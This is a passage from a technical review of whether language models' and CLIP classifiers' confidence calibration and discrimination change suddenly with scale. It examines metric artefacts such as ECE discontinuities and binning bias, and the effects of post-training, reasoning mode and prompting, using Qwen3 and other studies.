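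Multiplying probabilities across tokens cannot explain the P(True) entry in Wei and colleagues' table. That comparison used lettered options and true/false judgements, which take a single token, so there is no product to make a gradual change look abrupt. If the metric produced the jump there, the cause must lie in the expected calibration error (ECE).

### Two questions and a discontinuity

Consider a model that answers two questions, one correctly and one wrongly, with a confidence of 0.5 on both. Half of its answers at that confidence are right, so its ECE is 0. Now raise the confidence in the right answer by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ and lower the confidence in the wrong one by the same amount. If the ECE has no bins and groups only answers with exactly equal confidence, each answer now stands alone. The right answer misses its outcome by $1 - (0.5 + \varepsilon)$ and the wrong one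 by $0.5 - \varepsilon$, which is the same number, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.5 - \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = (0.5 - \varepsilon)^2$$

| Confidence in right answer | Confidence in wrong answer | Unbinned ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 1 | 0.249 |
| 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 1 | 0.160 |
| 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.010 |

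If the rows were four model sizes, the Brier score would improve steadily from the start. The AUROC would jump suddenly to perfect discrimination, and the ECE would show calibration collapsing at the same size.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show that the ECE is discontinuous: an arbitrarily small change in a model's confidences can change the ECE by almost one half. More data would not remove this jump, because the result is the same if the two questions stand for two equally common kinds of question. The jump occurs because the ECE groups answers by exact confidence, so the two kinds' successes and failures average out only while their confidences are identical.

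Błasiok and colleagues define a better measure, the true distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change in confidence that would make a model perfectly calibrated. In the second row of the table this distance is at most 0.001, because moving both confidences back to 0.5 would make the model calibrated. They prove that the ECE is never smaller than the true distance. A low ECE therefore guarantees that a model is close to calibrated, but a model with a high ECE may still be close.

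Binning hides the discontinuity but does not remove it. Błasiok and colleagues point out that with an odd number of equal-width bins, predictions of 0.499 and 0.501 share the middle bin and the ECE is about 0, while with an even number, a boundary separates them and the ECE is about one half. Something similar can happen with verbalised confidence. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and writes "90%" after every answer, while a slightly larger model with the same accuracy writes "91%" after right answers and "89%" after wrong ones. The larger model's ECE is 0.008 with fifteen equal-width bins and 0.17 with ten.

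It is less clear how often this matters in practice. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) prove that on a finite set of items the ECE can jump only where the model gives two or more items exactly the same confidence, which almost never happens when confidences vary freely. They also compared the ordinary binned ECE of standard image classifiers with a version made continuous by adding random noise to the logits. The two were nearly equal, and the binned ECE changed little between 10 and 100 bins. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to worry less about jumps, since a model close to calibration must also have a low ECE if the chance of being right varies continuously with confidence.

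These results are reassuring for softmax probabilities, which rarely tie, but less so for verbalised confidence, because a model that writes "90%" after hundreds of answers produces many ties.

Measures without the discontinuity exist. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, ask that a change in a forecast from 60% to 59.999% should not cause wild swings in a calibration measure, and one measure they recommend is the smooth calibration error. For confidence $r$ and outcome $y$, it is

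$$\mathrm{smCE} = \max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[w(r)\,(y - r)\bigr]$$

where $w$ ranges over functions with values between −1 and 1 that never change by more than the confidence does. Without the restriction on how fast $w$ can change, the same formula gives the ECE. In the two-question example, $w$ can differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ between the two answers, and the smooth calibration error is $\varepsilon(0.5 - \varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ that is 0.0005, against an ECE of 0.499. The true distance itself is a less practical choice: *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method is likely to exist.

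### Why switching to AUROC does not help

AUROC, which a researcher who distrusts the ECE might use instead, can jump when confidence barely changes. It counts a tie in confidence between a correct and an incorrect answer as one half, so breaking the tie changes that pair's score by half a point, however small the difference in confidence. If all the answers tie, tiny changes in confidence can move the AUROC from 0.5 to anywhere between 0 and 1.

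Rounding can produce such a jump in the AUROC of stated confidence. Suppose a model's internal probability is 0.82 for wrong answers and 0.84 for right ones, and the model states its confidence to the nearest ten per cent. Every answer gets "80%", so the AUROC is 0.5. In the next larger model, both probabilities are 0.02 higher. Wrong answers, at 0.84, still get "80%", but right answers, at 0.86, now get "90%", so the AUROC is 1. The internal probabilities for right and wrong answers differ by 0.02 in both models, and an AUROC computed from them would be 1 for both.

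As with the ECE, the risk is small when confidences are spread out. A test with 420 right and 180 wrong answers has 75,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Each wrong answer is in 420 of them, so changing its confidence can move the AUROC by at most 0.0056. A jump in AUROC between two neighbouring sizes is therefore better evidence of a large change in the model if few answers in either model share the same confidence. Someone who only sorts answers by confidence gains from the new ranking even if the gaps in confidence behind it are minute, but judging how much the model changed requires seeing those gaps.

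The Brier score is continuous, but its miscalibration and discrimination terms can jump. When the two confidences move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.501 and 0.499, the miscalibration term that Dimitriadis and colleagues define goes from 0 to 0.249 and the discrimination term from 0 to 0.25. The total barely moves because the two jumps almost cancel. A researcher who splits the score to find out which property improved therefore reintroduces the discontinuity.

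### A floor that looks like a plateau

The binned ECE has another defect, which appears even when no answers tie. It is an average of absolute gaps, and chance alone makes those gaps larger than zero. Take 600 answers in ten bins of 60, from a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence and accuracy are near 0.7 in every bin. The share of right answers in a bin will vary around 0.7 with a standard deviation of

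$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{60}} \approx 0.059$$

The average absolute deviation of a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ times its standard deviation, so the expected gap in each bin, and hence the expected ECE, is about 0.047. For $n$ answers in $M$ equally filled bins and accuracy $a$, the general formula is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\ \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)\,M}{n}}$$

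A perfectly calibrated model therefore scores about 0.05 on this test. The bias is smaller for badly calibrated models, because when the true gap is large, chance raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) confirms by simulation that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. It also finds that the number of bins matters a lot, and that bins with equal numbers of predictions give more accurate estimates than bins of equal width.

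Across a series of model sizes, the bias can produce an apparent threshold. The next table shows a hypothetical series in which each step up in size halves the true overconfidence, which is the same in every bin, while accuracy stays near 0.7.

| True calibration error | Expected ECE, 600 answers | Expected ECE, 6,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.080 |
| 0.04 | 0.058 | 0.040 |
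| 0.02 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.017 |

With 600 answers, calibration seems to improve quickly over the first three model sizes and then stop, although the true calibration error halves at every step. With 6,000 answers, the false plateau still appears, but at a lower error and starting at a larger model size.

The floor also depends on accuracy. If perfectly calibrated models rise from 5% to 50% accuracy over a size series, the factor $a(1-a)$ grows from 0.0475 to 0.25, and their expected ECE on 600 answers grows from 0.022 to 0.052. Calibration would seem to worsen with size although it had not changed. If small models fail to state a usable number on half the questions, only 300 answers remain, which raises their floor by about 40% and exaggerates the improvement in larger models.

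### Pass/fail rules

Pass/fail rules, such as a company's requirement that 95% of high-confidence answers be right, turn smooth trends into steps by design. How sharp the step looks depends on the size of the test. With 200 such answers, a model needs 190 right, and its chance of passing depends on its true accuracy on them:

| True accuracy on high-confidence answers | Chance of passing, 200 answers |
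|---|---|
| 92% | 7% |
| 94% | 34% |
| 96% | 82% |
| 98% | over 99% |

Each model takes the test once, so its result is a single pass or failure. Four models with these accuracies would most likely produce two failures followed by two passes. More data revealed a gradual trend behind the apparent jump in the arithmetic experiments, but here it makes the jump sharper. With 2,000 answers and the same 95% requirement, the 94% model passes about 3% of the time and the 96% model about 99% of the time. Statistical certificates that allow a system to answer some questions and defer the rest to a person are pass/fail tests of this kind, as are screens that declare a model's confidence valid or invalid.

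A cutoff on confidence can turn a gradual change in confidence into a jump in the number of answers a system can use. If the cutoff is 0.9 and a model's confidences cluster around 0.88, almost no answers qualify. When the cluster moves to 0.92 in the next model, almost all of them do. Schaeffer and colleagues created a jump in image models the same way, using a cutoff on reconstruction error.

### Thresholds that survive a continuous metric

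The main empirical reply is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du, Zeng and colleagues. They trained more than 30 language models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted performance on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of size. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. Performance improved steadily from the beginning on eight tests. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in both languages), it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

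Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous metrics to test whether the original metric caused the jump. The probability of the correct option also began to rise near the threshold. The Brier score was less clear because it was already falling before the threshold. This score sums the squared errors over all four options, so a model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$. The models did no better than this until they reached the threshold, and Du and colleagues conclude that the earlier fall was not an improvement at the task.

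For the study of confidence, that earlier fall may be the most interesting part of the result. If a model's probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_4$ carry no information about the correct option, its expected score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \sum_{j=1}^{4} q_j^2$$

which depends only on how unevenly the model spreads its probability. A model that guesses blindly but puts 0.55 on one option and 0.15 on each of the others scores 0.87. It is right a quarter of the time with a confidence of 0.55, so its ECE is 0.30. As its probabilities even out, the Brier score falls to 0.75 and the ECE to 0. The curves therefore suggest that calibration improved gradually while the models were still guessing, and that any ability to discriminate came later. Du and colleagues did not compute ECE or AUROC, so this remains an inference, but their saved models would allow a direct test.

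The same point weakens the LaMDA result. A Brier score that falls from 0.87 to 0.75 and then to 0.60 looks like a steady trend, but the model learned to spread its guesses more evenly in the first half and learned something about the answers only in the second. A smooth Brier curve therefore does not prove that an ability grew smoothly, unless the plot also marks the score for guessing.

Du and colleagues show that changing the metric does not remove every threshold. The threshold they found is a bend, with performance climbing gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. A model can reach that loss by training on more text or by having more parameters, so the model size at which the bend appears depends on the training data. They checked continuous metrics only on the two exams, and they note that losses are not comparable between models with different training texts or tokenizers. The result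 makes a real bend in discrimination plausible on hard tests, because a model that guesses blindly cannot recognise which of its answers are right. It provides no evidence of a sudden change in calibration.

### Sharp metrics that matter in use

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that metrics create jumps but argues that the jumps still matter. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), he compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak argues that many real tasks resemble the hurdle because they require a long chain of steps in which one mistake spoils the result. He adds that people often cannot break such a task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it, so even a perfect forecast of a model's loss may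 not show which tasks it will be able to do.

He also cites a case in which switching from error to loss does not smooth the curve. In experiments by Barak and others on networks learning parity (whether a selected set of bits contains an odd number of ones), both error and loss dropped abruptly during training. Only the weights on the relevant bits showed gradual progress. A continuous metric can miss gradual change inside a network, and researchers may find that change only if they know where to look. The experiments tracked a single network over training, so they are evidence about size only by analogy.

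Some tasks also require a system's confidence to be right at every step. If a system must recognise at each of 20 steps whether it needs help, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 98% raises its chance of judging all 20 correctly from 12% to 67%, assuming the steps are independent. That change matters to a developer deciding whether to let the system work alone.

But this is a usability threshold, which a model can cross while its calibration and discrimination both change gradually. Unpredictability is also a weaker argument for confidence than for reasoning tasks, because the quantities behind the metric are usually known. A researcher who has recorded the confidence and outcome of each answer from smaller models can apply any proposed cutoff or pass mark to those records, estimate how close each model came, and extend the trend to the next size.

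## The view that training and elicitation matter more than size

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways, such as their training after pretraining and whether they reason at length before answering. Researchers also differ in how they ask for confidence. According to the third view, these differences affect calibration and discrimination more than size does, and some apparent effects of size are effects of training or prompting. Testing this requires comparing models that differ in only one respect, and the Qwen3 models in the study by Tao and colleagues come closest to allowing that.

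### Eighty models on one exam

The study tested 80 language models, with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Every model received the same prompt, which asked it to reason briefly, hedge its wording if it was unsure, choose an option and state its confidence from 0 to 100. The study recorded each response's stated confidence and average token probability, and used a separate model, Llama 4 Maverick, to score its hedging.

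Larger models generally had lower ECE and higher AUROC. To isolate size, Tao and colleagues looked at Qwen3 models trained under similar conditions. They also sampled ten more responses per question from these models and measured how many agreed with the original answer. The table shows results for the post-trained versions with reasoning mode off.

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE, stated number | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, hedging | AUROC, agreement |
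|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.248 | 0.663 | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.763 | 0.628 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.399 | 0.499 | 0.584 | 0.616 | 0.778 | 0.698 |
| 4 billion | 0.529 | 0.370 | 0.691 | 0.654 | 0.743 | 0.735 |
| 8 billion | 0.587 | 0.320 | 0.712 | 0.572 | 0.732 | 0.734 |
| 14 billion | 0.632 | 0.266 | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| 32 billion | 0.697 | 0.228 | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.705 | 0.817 |

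The shape of the curve depends on the confidence signal, even though the models and questions are the same in every column. The AUROC of stated confidence is close to chance at 0.6 billion parameters and not much better at 1.7 billion. It then climbs and levels off from about 4 billion, while ECE keeps falling. The AUROC of agreement rises across almost the whole range of sizes. The AUROC of token probability falls to 0.572 at 8 billion parameters and recovers to 0.700 at 14 billion, which would look like sudden emergence to someone who had tested only those two models. The dip is unlikely to be sampling noise, because a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.571.

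For hedging, the trend is reversed, and small models discriminate better than large ones. Tao and colleagues inspected the responses and found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any expression of uncertainty. The judging model tended to score such responses as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong. The high AUROC therefore reflects how often failures to follow instructions coincide with wrong answers, and does not show that small models are good at expressing doubt.

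Missing data also complicate the comparison. Tao and colleagues dropped an average of 17% of responses for breaking the required format, and up to 5,000 of 12,032 for the smallest Qwen3 model. They checked that GPT-4.1 Mini scored about the same on random halves of the exam as on the full exam, but the responses that small models misformat are unlikely to be a random sample.

Size also predicts discrimination poorly across model families. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning answered 91.5% of questions correctly, but the AUROC of its stated confidence was only 0.578, slightly below that of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Even within Qwen3, a 30-billion-parameter model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token had a higher AUROC (0.733) than the 32-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters (0.689).

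### Post-training helps one signal and hurts another

Tao and colleagues conclude that post-training improves calibration and discrimination on all three signals, but their full results are less uniform. Each cell in the next table shows the value for the base model, which has only been pretrained, followed by the value after post-training.

| Parameters | ECE, stated number | ECE, token probability | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, token probability |
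|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.711 → 0.663 | 0.546 → 0.579 | 0.501 → 0.526 | 0.575 → 0.570 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.539 → 0.499 | 0.435 → 0.539 | 0.538 → 0.584 | 0.560 → 0.616 |
| 4 billion | 0.403 → 0.370 | 0.324 → 0.418 | 0.643 → 0.691 | 0.573 → 0.654 |
| 8 billion | 0.359 → 0.320 | 0.310 → 0.363 | 0.660 → 0.712 | 0.565 → 0.572 |
| 14 billion | 0.335 → 0.266 | 0.270 → 0.292 | 0.624 → 0.704 | 0.595 → 0.700 |
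| 30 billion (3 active) | 0.324 → 0.264 | 0.253 → 0.269 | 0.637 → 0.733 | 0.558 → 0.733 |

Post-training lowered the ECE of the stated number and raised the ECE of token probability at every size, each by 0.05 on average. It also improved discrimination for both signals, except for token probability in the smallest model.

This largely resolves a conflict with an older result. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) plotted the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the answer letters on part of MMLU. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and post-training hurt its calibration significantly, although the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried. Answer letters are tokens, and the calibration of token probabilities also got worse in Qwen3. The two studies seem to disagree only if one treats stated numbers and token probabilities as the same thing.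 Their token measures still differ, because Tao and colleagues averaged over the whole response, including the explanation, while OpenAI used only the answer letter.

Other studies also find that training affects the calibration of token probabilities. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 25.2% on a medical exam for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Using a pretrained model as a reference cut this to 5.4%. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a DPO-trained model was the worst calibrated of those compared, and that further fine-tuning designed to restore calibration helped. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that adjusting the temperature largely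 restored calibration in their preference-trained models. So post-training seems to distort the scale of token probabilities more than it damages their ranking.

### Why base models may be calibrated over meanings

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect good calibration before post-training, even for answers that a model can word in many ways. They ask a model the same question 50 times and group the responses by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The model's semantic confidence is the share of responses with the most common meaning. If 35 of the 50 responses mean Paris, its confidence is 0.7, and a semantically calibrated model gets 70% of the questions with that confidence right.

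Suppose that it is right only 60% of the time on those questions. The model could then lower its training loss by shifting some probability away from every wording of its favourite answer. For a response $z$ with probability $p(z)$, the adjusted probability is

$$\tilde{p}(z) \propto \begin{cases} p(z)\,e^{\tau} & \text{if } z \text{ has the favourite meaning} \\ p(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

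Setting $\tau = -0.44$ lowers the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6, and the average loss on these questions falls by

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment, with $\tau$ chosen separately for each confidence level, can lower its loss.

The remaining steps are partly conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining makes every improvement the model could easily learn, then ask when this particular one is easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to adjust its first token according to how the whole answer will probably turn out. It must therefore be able to predict its own answer, but it doesn't need to predict the correct one. They prove that if such predictions are available throughout the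 response, a small circuit added to the model can make the adjustment, but they do not prove that training would find this circuit.

The argument fails in three situations. The first is training with reinforcement learning or DPO, which do not minimise the pretraining loss, so the theory gives no reason to expect the model to stay calibrated. The second is chain-of-thought prompting, which can break calibration because a model cannot predict its answer to a hard problem until it has done the working. The third is testing on questions that do not resemble the training data. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions.

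The researchers ran more than 650 experiments on models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, while post-trained models were often overconfident. Among three related 7-billion-parameter models, the base model and the one with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through DPO. This difference fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. It also means that different kinds of post-training can affect calibration differently.

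Nakkiran and colleagues then tested the mechanism more directly. They added a small module to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained it to predict, from the question alone, the spread of answers the model would give. This prediction requires no information about which answers are right. The models for which it worked well were also better calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues' most important result on size is that even base models with 1 billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Because the training details of most models are not public, they used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error in base models that answered directly. These results make a sudden improvement in semantic calibration above 0.5 billion parameters unlikely. They contrast their findings with those from multiple-choice tests, where Kadavath and colleagues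 and others saw calibration improve with size.

Nakkiran and colleagues' result is much weaker evidence about discrimination than about calibration. They did not measure discrimination, and a model with the same confidence on every question can still be well calibrated. Size could also matter indirectly, if larger models can predict their own answers on harder questions. Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether the confidence models state in words follows a similar pattern.

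Their explanation does cover image classifiers, whose calibration varies much more between networks. Developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on new data starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers care more about the error rate and often train past that point, which leaves the classifier overconfident. On this account, training explains more of the poor calibration that Guo and colleagues found in larger image networks than size does.

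### Reasoning before the answer

Qwen3's reasoning mode adds a long chain of thought before the answer. In the 4-billion-parameter model, turning it on cut the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 0.370 to 0.165 and raised its AUROC from 0.691 to 0.783. Tao and colleagues argue that reasoning improves confidence estimates without needing higher accuracy, but accuracy rose at every size they tested, including from 53% to 77% at 4 billion parameters.

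That rise in accuracy can by itself account for the better calibration. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, the 4-billion-parameter model's average confidence was about 0.90 without reasoning and 0.93 with it, so confidence rose only slightly while accuracy moved closer to it. The higher AUROC is better evidence that reasoning made the confidence more informative.

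Nakkiran and colleagues found the opposite effect in mathematics, where base models became underconfident when they reasoned first. The most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples because individual attempts went wrong in different ways. Here too, the studies measured confidence differently. Tao and colleagues' models stated a number after the working, when they could take its outcome into account. Nakkiran and colleagues used agreement between samples, which reflects how much the attempts vary, even if each one ends in a confident answer.

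### The same model, asked differently

How researchers measure confidence can affect the result as much as a large change in model size. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring the answer's token probability. They tested five models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. The average AUROC of token probability was 0.568 when only the question and the word "Answer:" came before the answer, and 0.757 with the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. This difference of 0.19 is about as large as the gain in the AUROC of stated confidence from the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to the one with 8 billion.

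The AUROC of the stated numbers was 0.702 in both comparisons, higher than that of token probability in one and lower in the other. Average ECE was nearly the same with the bare question (0.309) and the full prompt (0.308), so it did not show that the models had gone from mostly underconfident to overconfident as their average token probability rose from 0.149 to 0.732. Most of this change came from the wording of the instruction. The effect also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters and was weaker in base models.

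The choice of which answer string to score also matters. Some researchers score the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own. Under the full prompt, this lowered the average token probability by 0.458, because the model would have written something else. Kim and Kang also asked models to rate answers supplied to them, and found that stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

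A model's stated confidence also depends on the scale it is given. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that six recent models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, and that each model's three most common answers made up at least 78% of its responses. They compared scales by metacognitive efficiency, a ratio meant to show how much of the available information about correctness a model's confidence captures. The ideal ratio is 1. Every model scored better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on a scale of 0 to 100.

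| Model | Efficiency, 0–100 | Efficiency, 0–20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.79 |

On the standard scale, Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored 0.76 and Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion, scored 0.82. Changing the range improved Maverick's score by slightly more than its 0.06 lead over the smaller Scout. The measure has weaknesses, however. Dai and Wang calculate both halves of the ratio from the same stated confidences, changing only the cutoff, and their cutoffs of 0.9 and 0.95 coincide with the numbers the models state most often. A small shift in the confidences the models usually state could therefore change the score considerably.

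Asking a model the same question several times also helps. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks. They took the most common answer among several samples and averaged the confidence the model stated each time it gave that answer. They also combined this average with the share of samples that gave that answer.

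| AUROC | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Two samples with both signals did better than eight with stated confidence alone. The average for mathematics gives a competition with 60 problems as much weight as a test with 1,351, and the gains would be smaller without the competition. More samples can also change which answer is the most common, so part of the improvement may come from different answers. In law, the AUROC of stated confidence rose only from 0.574 to 0.594 with eight samples.

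Fine-tuning can produce even larger changes in a model of fixed size. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, sampled a model's answers to each training question, converted the agreement among them into a realistic probability of being right, and trained the model to state that probability. On MMLU-Pro, this raised GPT-4.1 Mini's AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68 and lowered its ECE from 0.61 to 0.05, while accuracy stayed about the same. On school mathematics, the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76.

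The improvement only partly carried over to subjects outside the training data. Training on three other subjects raised a model's AUROC on medical questions from 0.71 to 0.75. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC also improved, but its ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18. Training the model to choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right did not improve the confidence it stated for single questions.

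Tao and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 Mini on the same exam. Without any fine-tuning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.765 and an ECE of 0.168, both far better than the values Steyvers and colleagues report before fine-tuning. The most likely reason is the prompt. Tao and colleagues asked for a short analysis first, and the model got 76% of the questions right. In the other study, an ECE of 0.61 with stated confidences around 0.9 implies an accuracy of only about 30%, so the model probably answered without working through the questions. If the two results had come from models of different sizes, the gap would look like a large effect of size.

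### When a new recipe looks like scale

Comparisons between generations of commercial models can confound size with training. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability. Calibration may improve with scale, as the paper suggests, but this comparison cannot show that it does, because the two models' training also differed.

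The Qwen3 results show how large the error can be. If a developer offered reasoning mode only in models with at least 8 billion parameters, an outside researcher would measure the ECE of stated confidence shown in the last column.

| Parameters | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning from 8 billion up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.663 | 0.556 | 0.663 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.499 | 0.249 | 0.499 |
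| 4 billion | 0.370 | 0.165 | 0.370 |
| 8 billion | 0.320 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| 14 billion | 0.266 | 0.096 | 0.096 |

In the last column, the error falls by 0.297 between 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and a researcher who did not know that the mode also changed would place a threshold there. The same step lowers the error by 0.050 with reasoning off in both models and by 0.092 with reasoning on in both. Size therefore explains between a sixth and a third of the drop, depending on which mode is used for the comparison. Discrimination results could mislead in the same way. The AUROC of stated confidence rises from 0.691 to 0.764 in the mixed series, but it falls slightly, from 0.783 to 0.764, with reasoning on in both models.

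Even so, the Qwen3 results do not support the strongest form of the third view. With reasoning off, going from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters lowers the ECE of stated confidence by 0.435, about nine times the average effect of post-training. Turning reasoning on lowers it by 0.11 to 0.25, depending on model size. Training and elicitation can easily matter more than the difference between two neighbouring model sizes, especially above 4 billion parameters, but size still makes a large difference over a fifty-fold range.

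The steepest change in discrimination also occurs without a change of mode. With reasoning on, the AUROC of stated confidence rises from 0.519, close to chance, at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.686 at 1.7 billion. The AUROC of token probability rises much less over the same step, from 0.713 to 0.786. The smallest model's token probabilities already separated many right answers from wrong ones, so the larger model may have improved mainly at expressing that information as stated confidence.

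## Do zero-shot classifiers become calibrated or discriminating suddenly?

Zero-shot classifiers compute their confidence directly from a softmax over the labels in the prompt, so they do not have to learn how to express it. This should make a sudden change with size easier to recognise, although CLIP's confidence depends heavily on one adjustable constant.

### What CLIP's multiplier does

With only two labels, whose similarities to the image differ by $\Delta$, CLIP's usual multiplier of 100 gives the better one a confidence of

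$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-100\,\Delta}}$$

With two labels, similarities of 0.28 and 0.26 therefore give confidences of 88% and 12%, and a difference of 0.046 raises the higher confidence to 99%. Confidence also depends on the number of labels. If one label's similarity is 0.02 higher than that of each of 999 others, its confidence is only 0.7%, and the difference must be 0.1 for it to reach 96%.

The multiplier is the inverse of a temperature that CLIP learns during training. For each image in a training batch, a softmax over the batch's captions gives the probability that each caption belongs to the image. The loss is the negative log probability of the right caption. Raising the multiplier lowers the loss on images whose right caption already scores highest, and raises it on images where a wrong caption scores much higher than the right one. Training does not compare confidence with accuracy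 on the labels that a user later writes, so the multiplier may be too high or too low for them.

SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, is trained to score each image–text pair separately instead of choosing among captions. *Language as a Label* (2025), a small study of recognising everyday postures, found that a single temperature brought the confidence of two CLIP-type models closer to their accuracy but helped SigLIP less, probably because SigLIP isn't trained to compare labels with each other. If a developer switched from CLIP's objective to SigLIP's at some model size, the ECE could jump there because of the new objective rather than the size.

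### Why researchers describe CLIP's calibration differently

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found CLIP "well-calibrated given its accuracy". *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (LeVine and colleagues, 2023) concluded that CLIP is miscalibrated.

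These conclusions are compatible because the researchers applied different standards to different models. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against error rate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared the original CLIP models with other models of similar accuracy. LeVine and colleagues used open versions of CLIP trained on public data and compared them with perfect calibration. The open versions trained on 400 million or 2 billion image–text pairs had ECEs between 3.2% and 6.7%, while two trained on only 12 or 15 million pairs had ECEs of about 27%.

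Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, also point to training data, citing earlier work that found some CLIP models poorly calibrated and attributed this to the source and quantity of their data. In their tests of 35 vision–language models, some ordinary ImageNet classifiers had a lower ECE before any correction. After temperature scaling, the vision–language models averaged an ECE of 0.05 and the ImageNet classifiers 0.15. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) still describes pretrained CLIP's calibration as strong.

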